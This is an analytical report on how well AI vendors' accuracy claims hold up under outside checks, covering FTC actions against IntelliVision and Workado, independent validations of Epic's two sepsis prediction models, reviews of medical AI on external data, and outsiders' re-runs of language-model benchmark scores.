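| Claim | What the FTC alleged |
|---|---|
| One of the highest accuracy rates on the market | False or misleading: no IntelliVision algorithm was in NIST's top 100 for false non-match rate |
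| Trained on millions of faces | False or misleading: trained on about 100,000 people |
| Zero gender or racial bias | False or unsubstantiated: error rates differed by sex and region of birth |
| Photos and videos cannot fool it | False or unsubstantiated: the company's tests could not support such an absolute claim |

The accuracy evidence came from NIST's published test results. IntelliVision had submitted algorithms in 2019, 2022 and 2023. The FTC did not give their exact ranks or error rates, and it checked the top 100 only on 19 December 2023.

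IntelliVision had made a claim about its rank, and its test results did not make it "one of the highest". It did somewhat better in one-to-many searches, where its 2022 algorithm ranked 74th and 95th in two categories, according to Biometric Update's *IntelliVision censured for misleading biometric accuracy and bias claims by FTC*. Its rank among products on the market may be higher, because NIST's lists include prototypes. A place outside the top 100 also does not make software bad, as Iris ID's result on border photographs showed.

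The business customers who heard this claim in sales presentations could have looked up the NIST results. Publishing results under developers' names evidently doesn't stop a developer from contradicting them.

NIST could not have checked the claim about training data, because it receives only compiled software. According to the FTC, IntelliVision used images of about 100,000 people and generated variants of those images. Ten variants of one image per person would make a million images without adding any new faces. IntelliVision referred to "millions of images" in one advertisement, which may have been literally true, but to "millions of faces" in another.

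### What "zero bias" means

All five commissioners voted for the IntelliVision complaint, but Andrew Ferguson, then a commissioner and now the FTC's chairman, wrote separately about the word "bias". He did not want the case to establish that software is unbiased only if its error rates are equal for every race and sex. Other definitions might depend on whether the developers intended to discriminate, how hard they tried to avoid disparities, or whether a disparity reflects real differences or limits that would be too expensive to overcome. Ferguson called the question "open to philosophical and political dispute".

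Ferguson still supported the charge, because IntelliVision had used the word "bias" without defining it. A reasonable customer could take "zero gender or racial bias" to mean equal error rates, and a seller must have evidence for every reasonable interpretation of its claim. Ferguson called the differences between groups substantial. The complaint says only that the rates differed, and neither document gives figures.

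This approach makes vague claims risky for sellers, which is fair because they choose the words. It also makes a claim of "zero" bias almost impossible to substantiate if bias means unequal error rates. Suppose a company tests its software on 10,000 matching pairs of photographs of men and 10,000 of women, and the software wrongly rejects exactly 1% of each. The true error rates could still differ by about 0.3 percentage points. The company could honestly advertise that it had found no difference and state this margin.

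### Workado's 98% and the students' test

Workado, formerly Content at Scale AI, sold its AI Content Detector mainly to marketers and other writers. Users pasted in a text, and the software highlighted sentences that seemed machine-written. From September 2023 to August 2024, unlimited use cost $49 a month. Workado advertised 98.3% accuracy on text from ChatGPT, GPT-4, Claude and Bard, and claimed that the detector had been trained on blog posts, Wikipedia entries and essays.

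According to the FTC's *Complaint* against Workado, students in Norway developed the underlying model for an undergraduate thesis and released it for anyone to use. They had trained it on research abstracts, half written by people and half by ChatGPT, and named it an "academic detector". Workado neither trained it further nor tested it on marketing copy. It took the 98.3% figure from the students' results on academic text.

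The students had also published results for non-academic text. On a mix of human-written and AI-written texts, the model classified at most 74.5% correctly. It recognised only 53.2% of the AI-written texts.

The FTC did not distinguish between these two figures when it announced the case in April 2025. It reported that "independent testing" had found an accuracy of 53% on general-purpose content, and an official added that the product "did no better than a coin toss". But 53% is the share of AI-written texts that the model identified, not its overall accuracy. The testers were independent of Workado, but they had developed the model themselves, so the test was not independent in the usual sense.

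The difference affects how useful the model was. If the 53.2% and 74.5% come from the same test, and half the texts in it were human, the model must have classified about 96% of the human texts correctly. Out of 1,000 AI-written and 1,000 human texts, it would have correctly flagged 532 AI-written texts and wrongly flagged about 42 human ones. A coin toss would have flagged about 500 of each. The model's main weakness was that about a third of the texts it passed as human would have been AI-written. That is a serious fault for marketers who wanted to know whether others would recognise their text as AI-generated.

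The model probably failed outside academic writing because a classifier learns whatever separates the two groups in its training data. The patterns in ChatGPT's research abstracts may not appear in its encyclopedia articles or advertisements, and a model will tend to classify text without those patterns as human. The students also released a version trained partly on Wikipedia introductions, and its almost perfect results on text of that kind support this explanation.

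The students probably also used those introductions as the non-academic text when they tested the academic detector, since their project had only two collections, abstracts and Wikipedia introductions. If so, the change of AI model may have contributed to the poor result along with the change of subject, because an older model, GPT-3, had written the AI versions of the introductions. Neither the 98.3% nor the 53.2% would then measure how well the detector worked on marketing copy from newer chatbots.

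Workado offered little public defence. Its representative could not be reached when the FTC announced the case, according to Law360's *FTC Requires Co. To Cease Inaccurate AI Detection Claims*. Workado neither admitted nor denied the allegations in the settlement, published as the FTC's *Decision and Order*. The *Decision and Order* required the company to send customers an FTC-drafted letter stating that it had stopped making the claims and would not make new ones "unless we can prove them".

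### What the orders require

The FTC finalized the IntelliVision order in January 2025 and the Workado order in August. Both last 20 years and, like Evolv's order, require evidence before any new claim about accuracy. IntelliVision must also test its software before claiming that it is free of bias or can detect spoofs. According to a summary by the law firm Faegre Drinker, *FTC Sends a Reminder to Facial Recognition Tech Companies* (2025), the company must record the test methods and the number and source of the images and people.

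Workado's record-keeping duties closely match its mistake. It must keep its test data and document how it avoided overlap with the training data and why the test data suits the way customers will use the product. It must also keep any evidence that contradicts its claims. The order requires timely evidence, which may well require new tests as chatbots change, but it doesn't require Workado to update its software. CyberScoop's *Workado settles with FTC over allegations it inflated its AI detectors’ capabilities* interpreted the order more strictly, as requiring new tests and software updates every time Workado repeats a claim.

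Neither company had to pay a fine. The Workado order does not require refunds for subscribers, and the FTC announced no payment by IntelliVision. If the companies break their orders, each violation can cost IntelliVision up to $51,744 and Workado up to $53,088. A company that expects such a settlement has little financial reason to pay for a test before advertising, although bad publicity may be a deterrent.

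The orders also don't require an independent test. EPIC (2025), an American privacy group, asked the FTC to add one to the Workado order, arguing that ordinary customers can't check a company's AI claims. The Center for AI and Digital Policy made the same request and also wanted Workado to publish the detector's performance on its website. The FTC refused both groups, replying that a company's evidence "can include independent testing" but that the order already dealt adequately with the alleged conduct.

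The FTC apparently considered making the evidence public. Its *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order* (2025) describes a provision that would have required Workado to post a description of its evidence within a day of making a claim. The FTC's *Decision and Order* (2025), the version proposed in April, lacks this provision, though both the proposed and final texts still refer to a "Public Statement Regarding Competent and Reliable Evidence." As a result, the FTC can inspect Workado's future tests, but customers and researchers can't.

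### The FTC in 2026

The FTC continued this line of enforcement after the change of administration in January 2025. It had brought the IntelliVision case under Lina Khan, and all three remaining commissioners approved the Workado order under Ferguson. Faegre Drinker had predicted that the agency might lose interest in racial bias but would still pursue companies that claimed their algorithms were error-free.

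In August 2026 the FTC (2026) finalised orders requiring Cox Media Group and two other firms to pay a total of $930,000 over allegedly false claims about an AI marketing service called "Active Listening". The payment makes this settlement harsher than the two earlier ones. But the case did not depend on a measured accuracy figure, so it is weak evidence that the FTC would bring another case like Workado's.

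On 1 July the FTC proposed a policy statement on AI accuracy. Inside Privacy's *FTC Seeks Comment on Proposed Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy* (2026) contrasts this with the agency's earlier AI initiatives, which largely concerned deceptive claims about what AI could do. Under the FTC's *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), a company may deceive consumers if it steers a system's output against their reasonable expectations, even to comply with a state law. The company may avoid deceiving them by making truthful statements about the model's aims.

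Under the proposal, sellers would still be responsible for what customers reasonably understand their claims to mean, but it reopens the argument about bias. The National Consumer Law Center's *Proposed Policy Would Create Confusion and Reduce Compliance with Antidiscrimination Laws* accuses the FTC of treating any attempt to correct bias as a loss of accuracy. NIST's 2019 study suggests that, at least in face recognition, correcting bias need not reduce accuracy.

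### Verdicts on settled allegations

The FTC needs only "reason to believe" that a company has broken the law to issue a complaint, and both companies settled, so no court examined the evidence. But the NIST rankings and the students' results don't depend on the settlements. The rankings overturn IntelliVision's claim that its software is among the most accurate. NIST's results also overturn the company's "zero bias" claim, if bias means unequal error rates. The spoofing claim remains unresolved, because the FTC cited no test in which a photo or video fooled the software.

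Workado's 98% claim is overturned rather than narrowed, though it is a closer call. The students did measure about 98% on research abstracts, but Workado sold the detector for marketing copy and advertised that it had learned from blogs and Wikipedia, so the company can't rely on a result for academic text.

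## The Epic sepsis model and outside checks of medical AI

Workado's customers would have struggled to measure its detector's accuracy themselves. Hospitals can check medical software more easily because they hold their patients' records and eventually learn who fell ill. In 2021, University of Michigan researchers used such records to test a sepsis warning model from Epic Systems and found it far less accurate than Epic had reported.

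Epic sells electronic health record software, which 56% of US hospitals and health systems used at the time, and its sepsis model was included in that software. Sepsis contributes to about one in three US hospital deaths. Early treatment saves lives, but the first symptoms are vague, so the model was meant to flag patients whom staff might otherwise miss.

The first version of the Epic sepsis model is a logistic regression, which adds up weighted facts about a patient and converts the total into a risk score from 0 to 100. The facts include age, existing illnesses, vital signs, laboratory results, medication and procedures. Epic built and validated the model on 405,000 patient encounters, according to Jercich in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. The software recalculates the score every 15 to 20 minutes and can alert staff when it reaches a threshold, which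 Epic recommended setting between 5 and 8.

Epic reported in its documents that its sepsis model had an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83. By June 2021, 170 customers with hundreds of hospitals were using the model, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*. Michigan researchers described their study of the model as its first independent validation.

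### The 2021 validation

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021) covers 38,455 hospitalisations at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's health system, between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 (7%) of them. The Epic model's AUC was 0.63 (95% confidence interval 0.62 to 0.64), so chance can't explain the gap between this result and the developer's claim.

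An AUC of 0.63 does not mean that 63% of the alerts were correct. Michigan Medicine used a threshold of 6, which is within Epic's recommended range. The study reports the numbers of alerts and missed cases, and the other figures in this table were calculated by subtraction.

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

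The model found 843 of the 2,552 sepsis cases, a sensitivity of 33%. Its specificity was 83%, meaning it wrongly flagged 17% of patients without sepsis. Because most patients did not have sepsis, these false alarms far outnumbered the cases it found. Only 12% of the 6,971 patients it flagged had sepsis, so staff would have had to examine about eight flagged patients to find one case. Among patients picked at random, about 7% would have had sepsis.

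Staff were already treating many of the patients the model found. The model flagged only 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time, or one for every 38 patients with an alert. Of the 1,709 patients with sepsis it missed, 60% received timely antibiotics anyway, Healthcare Innovation reported. Staff would have had even more work if they had responded to every high score instead of only the first, because they would have had to evaluate 109 patients to find one who would develop sepsis within four hours.

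The share of correct alerts depends heavily on how common sepsis is. Bennett, Russell and colleagues (2019), in *Accuracy of the Epic Sepsis Prediction Model in a Regional Health System*, had earlier tested the model at five Colorado hospitals, with an Epic employee among the co-authors. At a threshold of 5, 44% of flagged patients had sepsis, compared with 18% of all patients in the study. If 18% of the Michigan patients had had sepsis, with the same sensitivity and specificity, about 30% of the alerts there would have been correct. AUC doesn't depend on how common sepsis is in this way, and the Colorado figure of 0.73 was already slightly below Epic's range.

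### Echoing the doctors

The results differed mainly because Epic and the Michigan researchers defined sepsis and its onset differently. Epic counted patients whom hospitals had billed for sepsis treatment. It dated the onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics or lab work, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. The Michigan researchers used clinical criteria based on those of two federal health agencies, and counted only scores from before a patient met those criteria.

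Epic's definition allowed the model to perform well by flagging patients whom doctors already suspected of having sepsis. A doctor who suspects sepsis may order a lactate test, then a blood culture, then antibiotics, and each order enters the patient's record. The model used antibiotics as an input, so its score could rise because a doctor had already started treatment. Counting that score as a successful prediction makes the model look accurate, but the doctor learns nothing new from the alert. Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan study's leaders, said that Epic had in effect built a model to predict the cases clinicians noticed, at the moment they noticed them, although clinicians are known to miss some. He considered Epic's definition imprecise and of little clinical use, though he didn't think the company had made an error in its analysis.

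In the Colorado study, patients reached the alert threshold a median of seven hours after their first lactate test, an early sign of the problem. Bennett and colleagues noted that the hospitals' existing sepsis programme might have identified some of these patients by then. The model was not running in the emergency departments, which may explain part of the delay.

Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) tested this explanation in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*. They used 77,582 hospitalisations at Michigan, 4.9% of which involved sepsis, and gave each patient the model's highest score before a cut-off, which they then moved earlier. The earliest cut-off was the first order for antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test, which they treated as a sign that a clinician suspected sepsis.

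| Scores counted | AUC | Sepsis cases flagged | Alerts that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Before the first sign of treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The model did better than Epic had claimed when every score was counted, but no better than guessing when only scores from before treatment were counted. With only those earlier scores, a patient with an alert was about as likely to have sepsis as any other patient. The middle row also shows that the 2021 study's results, based on a similar cut-off, were fairly favorable to the model. In 85% of sepsis cases, clinicians had ordered a test or treatment before the patient met the criteria.

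Echoing explains only part of the last drop. Early in a stay the record contains less information, which makes prediction harder for any model. To allow for this, Kamran and colleagues built a simple model that used vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits but no doctors' orders. Its AUC fell from 0.60 to 0.51 when they moved the cut-off, while Epic's fell from 0.62 to 0.47. Lack of early data may therefore explain more than half of the drop in Epic's model. This suggests that removing antibiotics from the inputs would not have been enough to make the model useful for early warnings.

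An AUC below 0.5 is also odd, since it means that patients who later developed sepsis tended to score lower than the others. The method may partly explain this. Doctors act early on patients with sepsis, so these patients had little time to reach a high score before the cut-off. Other patients had more chances to reach one if their scores covered more of their stay.

*External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) examined 145,885 emergency department visits in Houston in 2023 and also found that many alerts came too late. The model raised an alert in 7,183 visits, and in 2,253 of those (31%) the patient had sepsis at some point during the stay. In half of these sepsis cases, the alert came after the sepsis had begun. If an alert counts as correct only when sepsis follows within six hours, the share of correct alerts falls to under 8%.

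### Epic's replies

Epic said in 2021 that the Michigan researchers had ignored the tuning a hospital must do before using the model. It said their threshold was low and suited a rapid response team that "wants to cast a wide net", and that doctors and nurses on the wards would need a higher one. A higher threshold would have reduced false alarms but raised the share of sepsis cases missed above 67%. The choice of threshold can't explain the model's AUC of 0.63, because AUC covers all thresholds.

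Epic also pointed out that the model would probably have identified 183 patients who might otherwise have been missed, which matches the study's count. Whether that benefit justifies almost 7,000 alerts depends on how much work each alert causes and whether staff start to ignore them.

The researchers also criticised the spread of "confidential, non–peer-reviewed model performance documents". Epic replied that hospital administrators could see the full formula and that it published accuracy figures on a website for customers. Customers therefore had more information than buyers of most products in the earlier cases, but patients and researchers without access to a customer's system did not.

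Epic's strongest argument rests on patient outcomes. It cited a study of 11,500 patients at Prisma Health in South Carolina that associated use of the system with a 4% reduction in sepsis deaths. Researchers at MetroHealth, a Cleveland hospital system, and Case Western Reserve University found that patients received antibiotics faster with Epic's warnings, according to Siwicki's *Epic's director of nursing discusses new research*. After the 2024 Michigan study, Epic said that customers had published results including a 44% reduction in the odds of dying from sepsis, according to *Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds* in Becker's Hospital Review.

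These results are compatible with the poor accuracy figures, because an alert about a patient whom a doctor already suspects of having sepsis may still speed up treatment, for instance by prompting a pharmacist to prepare the antibiotics. But hospitals often change their staffing and procedures when they introduce an alert, so a fall in deaths may have other causes. Kamran and colleagues also cite a study in which the model did not reduce the time to antibiotics. Better outcomes at some hospitals also don't show that the AUC Epic advertised is correct at others.

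### The second version

*Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*, in Becker's Hospital Review, reports that Epic began developing a new model in February 2021, four months before the Michigan study appeared, and released it in 2022. The new model uses Sepsis-3, an international definition based on suspected infection and failing organs. Epic said this definition did not exist when it developed the first model.

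The second version replaces the single formula with a large set of small decision trees, each correcting errors left by the previous ones. It uses 66 inputs, selected from several hundred candidates. Hospitals can also retrain it on their own records. Epic told researchers in February 2025 that the second version's AUC was 0.83 to 0.86 at three test sites.

*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested Epic's sepsis model on 227,091 patient encounters at four health systems. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 198,494 encounters at Mass General Brigham in Massachusetts. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) studied 31,951 hospitalisations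 at Tufts Medicine, also in Massachusetts, using the version Epic supplies before any local retraining.

| Health system | AUC | Sepsis cases flagged | Alerts that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 60% | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 60% | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare, Georgia | 0.90 | 60% | 25% |
| MetroHealth, Ohio | 0.92 | 60% | 20% |
| Mass General Brigham | 0.89 | 82% | 11% |
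| Tufts Medicine | 0.86 | 62% | 14.5% |

All six AUCs use the Sepsis-3 definition and fall within or above Epic's range. Tuttle and colleagues also cite an earlier study of 35,076 emergency department visits that found an AUC of 0.90. Wong and colleagues ran the first version silently on the same patients, and its AUC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84. The new version was better at every site and threshold.

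The new version also depends much less on doctors' suspicions. When Wong and colleagues counted only scores recorded before the first order for antibiotics, a lactate test or a culture, the AUC fell by only 0.01 to 0.03. At Mass General Brigham, cutting off the scores at the first blood culture or antibiotic order made no difference under Sepsis-3. Cutting them off at the first lactate test reduced the AUC from 0.89 to 0.75, still far above the first version's 0.47 at Michigan.

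The definition of sepsis itself still depends partly on clinicians' judgment. Under Sepsis-3 as these studies applied it, a patient counts as having a suspected infection only if a clinician orders a culture and antibiotics. If everyone overlooks a case, it doesn't count as sepsis, so the model isn't penalised for missing it, even though a warning would be most valuable for these patients.

An alert can also improve the model's measured accuracy by prompting a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics, which make the patient more likely to meet the sepsis definition. This could have raised the results at Wong and colleagues' four sites, where staff saw the alerts. But the AUCs were still 0.89 at Mass General Brigham and 0.86 at Tufts, where staff did not see them, so this effect is unlikely to explain the improvement.

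The new figures are less impressive than they look because they exclude patients who developed sepsis in the first hour of care. Wong and colleagues left these patients out on Epic's advice, since the model is unreliable in that hour if no blood count is available. They made up 30% of sepsis cases at Michigan, so a threshold that found 60% of the remaining cases found about 42% of all cases.

Second, the AUCs in the table use one score per patient, usually the highest, but staff see a series of scores that may set off alerts at any time. Tuttle and colleagues imitated this by comparing the model's score at every hour of a patient's stay with whether sepsis followed within eight hours. The average AUC fell from 0.86 to 0.62, and there were 24 false alerts for every correct one. Many hospitals silence repeated alerts to spare their staff. When Tuttle and colleagues silenced them for eight hours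 after each alert, the AUC fell to 0.53, probably because early false alerts suppressed later correct ones.

Other hospitals got better results per prediction, with an AUC of 0.84 at Mass General Brigham for sepsis within eight hours and 0.75 to 0.85 at Wong and colleagues' sites for sepsis within 12. Local retraining may explain part of the difference, since Tufts had not done any, and the method of calculation may explain another part. At Tufts, sepsis and high scores were both most common soon after arrival. Pooling all hours therefore raises the AUC if the model scores new arrivals higher than patients on their third day, whereas Tuttle and colleagues compared patients at the same hour of their stay.

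The model's AUC also still depends on how sepsis is defined. On the same patients at Mass General Brigham, it was 0.85 under a definition for public health surveillance, 0.89 under Sepsis-3 and 0.94 under one based on Medicare's quality rules, so a vendor could honestly advertise any of the three figures.

Retraining makes independent tests harder to apply elsewhere, because each hospital that retrains the model gets a slightly different version, and a good result for one version doesn't confirm that another is accurate. The score needed to find 60% of cases ranged from 14 to 37 at Wong and colleagues' four sites, so a hospital that copied another's threshold could miss many cases or give its staff too many alerts. Wong and colleagues advise every hospital to run its own validation.

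Better results for the new version also don't help hospitals that never switched. In August 2025, four years after the Michigan study, more than 100 organisations still used the first version, while 95 organisations with 731 hospitals used the second.

### How often medical models lose accuracy elsewhere

Epic's case became famous because the model was widespread and the result was bad, so it doesn't show how common such failures are. Systematic reviews, which collect all the studies that meet fixed criteria, give a better idea. Yu, Mohajer and Eng (2022), in *External Validation of Deep Learning Algorithms for Radiologic Diagnosis*, found 86 algorithms for reading medical images whose developers or others had tested them on outside data. Compared with the results on internal data:

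- 70 of the 86 (81%) did worse;
- 42 (49%) lost at least 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1;
- 21 (24%) lost at least 0.10.

The 24% is a better guide to serious losses than the 81%. Even if the algorithms were equally good on both kinds of data, chance alone would make about half of them do slightly worse on the outside data, so the 81% is not a failure rate. A loss of 0.10 is harder to attribute to chance, unless the test was small.

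*Radiology artificial intelligence*, another review, gives a similar estimate. Among 77 studies that allowed a direct comparison, performance fell by 6% on average, and results ranged from a 4% improvement to a 44% loss. In 60 of the 77, the drop was 10% or less, so at most 17 (22%) had a larger drop.

In newer reviews of particular diseases, the loss of performance on external data ranges from almost none to large. *Deep learning for detecting early gastric cancer with white-light endoscopy* reports an average AUC of 0.97 on internal data and 0.89 on external data, although only four studies had external results and there were signs of publication bias. In *Diagnostic Performance of Machine Learning for Systemic Lupus Erythematosus*, average sensitivity was 0.92 in studies with only internal tests and 0.90 in those with external ones. This small gap is weak reassurance because the two averages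 come from different models, and the external results varied so much that the review's predicted range for sensitivity in a new study ran from 0.32 to 0.99.

*Machine Learning for Parkinson's Disease Biomarkers* lists results study by study. The AUC of one model that detects the disease from speech recordings fell from 0.98 to 0.78 on groups of speakers outside its training data. The accuracy of a model for brain scans rose from 96.4% to 98.2% at another hospital. An average of the two results would not help a hospital choose between the models.

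These reviews all compare outside results with the researchers' own internal tests, not with vendors' marketing claims. The gap could be larger for vendors' claims, because a vendor may advertise only its best result. It could also be smaller, because a finished product may have been trained on data from more hospitals than a research prototype and so lose less accuracy at a new one.

The reviews also cover only models that somebody tested on outside data. In *Radiology artificial intelligence*, 31% of the studies used external validation. *AI for Health Care Quality and Patient Safety*, a broader review, found external or multicentre validation in only 5.5% of its records. If researchers are less likely to run or publish an outside test that they expect to go badly, the true losses are larger than those in the reviews.

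Most direct comparisons with vendors' claims are single cases. *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026) compares two of them, Epic's model and IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommended cancer treatments. IBM had publicised that Watson agreed with a panel of doctors in as many as 96% of lung cancer cases. A Korean study found 48.9% agreement for colon cancer, or 65.8% if options that Watson listed "for consideration" also counted. The Korean result does not overturn IBM's, because the cancers were different and Korean guidelines and insurance rules differ from those Watson followed, but it does show that a hospital could not assume 96% agreement for its own patients. Agreement also doesn't measure whether a treatment is correct, since a system that only repeated the doctors' choices would score 100% even if those choices were wrong.

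### Verdicts on Epic's two versions

The first version's AUC at Michigan was at least 0.13 below the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic claimed, a larger drop than for about three quarters of the imaging algorithms in Yu and colleagues' review. But outside researchers have also reproduced Epic's figures, so the claim is narrowed rather than overturned. Kamran and colleagues measured an AUC above Epic's range when they counted scores from the whole hospital stay, and Wong and colleagues measured 0.84 at the best of their four sites without doing so. The AUC therefore depends on the hospital and on whether late scores are counted. The claim holds up much less well as evidence of early warning, because the model had no predictive value at Michigan before doctors acted.

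The test results confirm Epic's claim of 0.83 to 0.86 for the second version on the measure Epic used, one score per patient under Sepsis-3. The lowest of the six results, 0.82 at Michigan, is within measurement error of that range. But between 74% and 89% of the patients flagged in those tests did not have sepsis.

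## Language-model scores re-run by outsiders

Checking a sepsis model requires thousands of patients' records. Outsiders can check many language-model scores far more easily, because the benchmark questions are public and developers sell access to their models or offer them for download. Most scores that outsiders have re-run under similar conditions have held up. The largest reported gaps come mainly from differences in prompts, harnesses or tools.

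### Epoch AI's comparison of eight models

The research group Epoch AI compared developers' scores on GPQA Diamond, the set of 198 science questions, with its own. It used one model from each of eight developers, the best it had tested itself. The last column of the table shows the smallest gap that would have been statistically significant.

| Model | Reported | Measured | Gap | Standard error | Significant gap |
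|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | 85.7% | 84.5% | +1.2 | 2.2 | 4.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 (Anthropic) | 74.9% | 73.2% | +1.7 | 3.2 | 6.3 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5% | 71.7% | −0.2 | 3.2 | 6.3 |
| Llama 4 Maverick (Meta) | 69.8% | 67.0% | +2.8 | 2.8 | 5.5 |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | 87.5% | 87.0% | +0.5 | 2.0 | 3.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 86.4% | 84.8% | +1.6 | 2.6 | 5.1 |
| Qwen 3 (Alibaba) | 71.1% | 70.7% | +0.4 | 2.7 | 5.3 |
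| Mistral Large 2407 | 48.6% | 51.3% | −2.7 | 2.7 | 5.3 |

For each of eight models, Epoch AI divided the gap between the developer's score and its own by the standard error of its own score. For GPT-5, the result, called z, is (85.7 − 84.5) / 2.2 = 0.55, well short of the 1.96 needed for significance. If OpenAI's figure were exactly right, chance would still produce a gap of at least 1.2 points 59% of the time. All eight z-values were between −1 and 1. Epoch AI concluded that systematic overestimation is rare, and it found no evidence that developers had inflated their scores by taking the majority answer from many attempts.

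However, the test could easily have missed modest inflation. If Google had added five points to Gemini's true score, the test would have missed the difference about half the time.

Six of the eight reported scores were also higher than Epoch AI's. One of the other two, Mistral's, came from an outside evaluator that Mistral had endorsed, because the company had published no GPQA score. That leaves seven self-reported scores, six of them higher than Epoch AI's, with an average gap of 1.1 points across all seven. Seven coin tosses would produce six or more heads about 6% of the time, so this is weak evidence of a small bias in the developers' favour. Developers may get higher scores simply because they know which settings suit their models.

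The scores also agree more closely than the standard errors would predict. By chance alone, about a third of the gaps should have exceeded one standard error, but none did. This is probably because Epoch AI's standard errors include uncertainty from the choice of questions, whereas both sides used the same 198. Every self-reported score on those questions was within three points of the outside result.

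GPQA Diamond is easy to re-run because the model only has to choose one of four answers. Epoch AI now calls it clearly saturated, meaning the best models score too high for it to separate them. The comparison therefore shows little about harder tests, such as those behind the disputes over OpenAI's o3 on FrontierMath and its Astra model on ARC-AGI-3, which the next section covers.

### What the Evaluation Cards audit counted

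Reuel and colleagues covered far more benchmarks. In June 2026 their database held 101,955 results for 5,816 models. Of its 49,865 model-benchmark pairs, 98.2% had results from only one party.

Many of these pairings had only an outsider's result, so 98.2% is not the share of developers' claims that nobody had checked. On MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, the database had only outside results for 383 of 401 models, only the developer's for six, and both for 12. Outsiders had therefore tested 12 of the 18 models that had a developer's score. Developers were the only source most often for agentic benchmarks, at 15.1%, and rarely for safety benchmarks, at 0.8%.

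Reuel and colleagues found 181 cases in which they could compare scores from different organisations for the same model, benchmark and metric. In 94 of these (51.9%), the scores differed by more than 5% of the metric's range, which is five points on a scale from 0 to 100.

The paper also reports a much lower figure, 7.2%, which is a share of all pairings with results from more than one party. There were about 900 of these, or 1.8% of all pairings, and about 65 of them had at least one metric that differed by more than the threshold. The 94 cases can fit into 65 pairings because a benchmark may have several metrics. Most of the 900 pairings apparently had no two scores on the same metric, but the 7.2% still counts them in its denominator. The 51.9% is therefore the better guide to how often comparable scores disagreed.

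Both figures are based on the gap between the highest and lowest scores, regardless of who reported them, so neither measures inflation. Both scores may come from outsiders, as they did for GPT-5 on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems. Those scores ranged from 84.7% on the website LLM Stats to 98.9% from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis. For Meta's Llama 3.2 on MMLU-Pro, the scores were 20.9% from Hugging Face, a website for sharing models, and 61.8% from Arcadia Impact, another outside organisation. Llama 3.2 comes in several sizes, so the two may have tested different models.

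The threshold also isn't adjusted for the size of the test. A five-point gap could easily be due to chance on GPQA Diamond, which has 198 questions, but would be about eight standard errors on MMLU-Pro, which has 12,000.

The 181 comparisons are also not a representative sample. On MMLU-Pro, 166 models had results from at least two organisations, and Reuel and colleagues flagged large differences between organisations for only six. If the 181 comparisons had included all 166 models, fewer than 94 would have exceeded the threshold. A different selection of benchmarks could have produced a much lower rate of disagreement.

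Outsiders often lack the information to find out why two scores differ. In the database, 96.5% of results lacked either the temperature (which controls how random a model's answers are) or the maximum answer length. For 180 pairings with results from both a developer and an outsider, the developers' entries contained none of these basic settings, while the outsiders' entries contained 16.6% of them on average. Some developers may have published the settings in a report that the database did not capture.

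*The novelty exposed* (2026) examined 40 technical reports on open-weight models, whose files anyone can download. In 22 of them, developers copied some or all of their rivals' scores from other reports, which may have used different methods. Developers re-ran the rival models under one set-up in only eight reports, and only eight included any evaluation by a third party.

Users of open-weight models complain that they can't reproduce scores. *When Models Meet Users* (2026) found this problem in about half of 12 benchmark discussions on Hugging Face, including some where users had followed the developer's recommended configuration. But the sample is very small, and users who get the expected score have little reason to post about it.

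### How prompts changed MMLU scores

Re-runs from the GPT-4 era show how much the choice of prompt used to matter. In *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM*, Mai and Liang used Stanford University's HELM testing software to test 25 models on MMLU, the easier predecessor of MMLU-Pro. They gave nearly every model the same prompts, with five worked examples for each of the 57 subjects, and asked for a single letter as the answer.

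The outside testers' scores ranged from 5.0 points below the developers' to 1.8 points above. Twelve were lower and 13 were higher, but the differences don't look random when the models are grouped by access.

| | Models | Lower than reported | Higher than reported | Average difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed models (Claude, GPT-4, Gemini, PaLM 2) | 8 | 8 | 0 | −3.1 points |
| Open-weight models | 17 | 4 | 13 | +0.5 points |

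Chance can't explain the largest gaps, because MMLU has about 14,000 questions. One explanation is that outsiders could not repeat the tests of closed models exactly. OpenAI and Google tested GPT-4 and PaLM 2 on internal versions that outsiders could not use. Anthropic's service rejected the standard prompt for Claude 2 models, and Claude 3 tended to reply in full sentences until Mai and Liang added an instruction to give only a letter. Companies selling closed models may also have put more effort into finding prompts that raised their scores. Many developers had not published their prompts in enough detail to separate these explanations.

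Outside testers also disagreed with each other. Google reported a score of 71.8% for Gemini 1.0 Pro. Akter and colleagues measured 65.2%, which suggested that Google had seriously overstated the score, but Mai and Liang later measured 70.0%.

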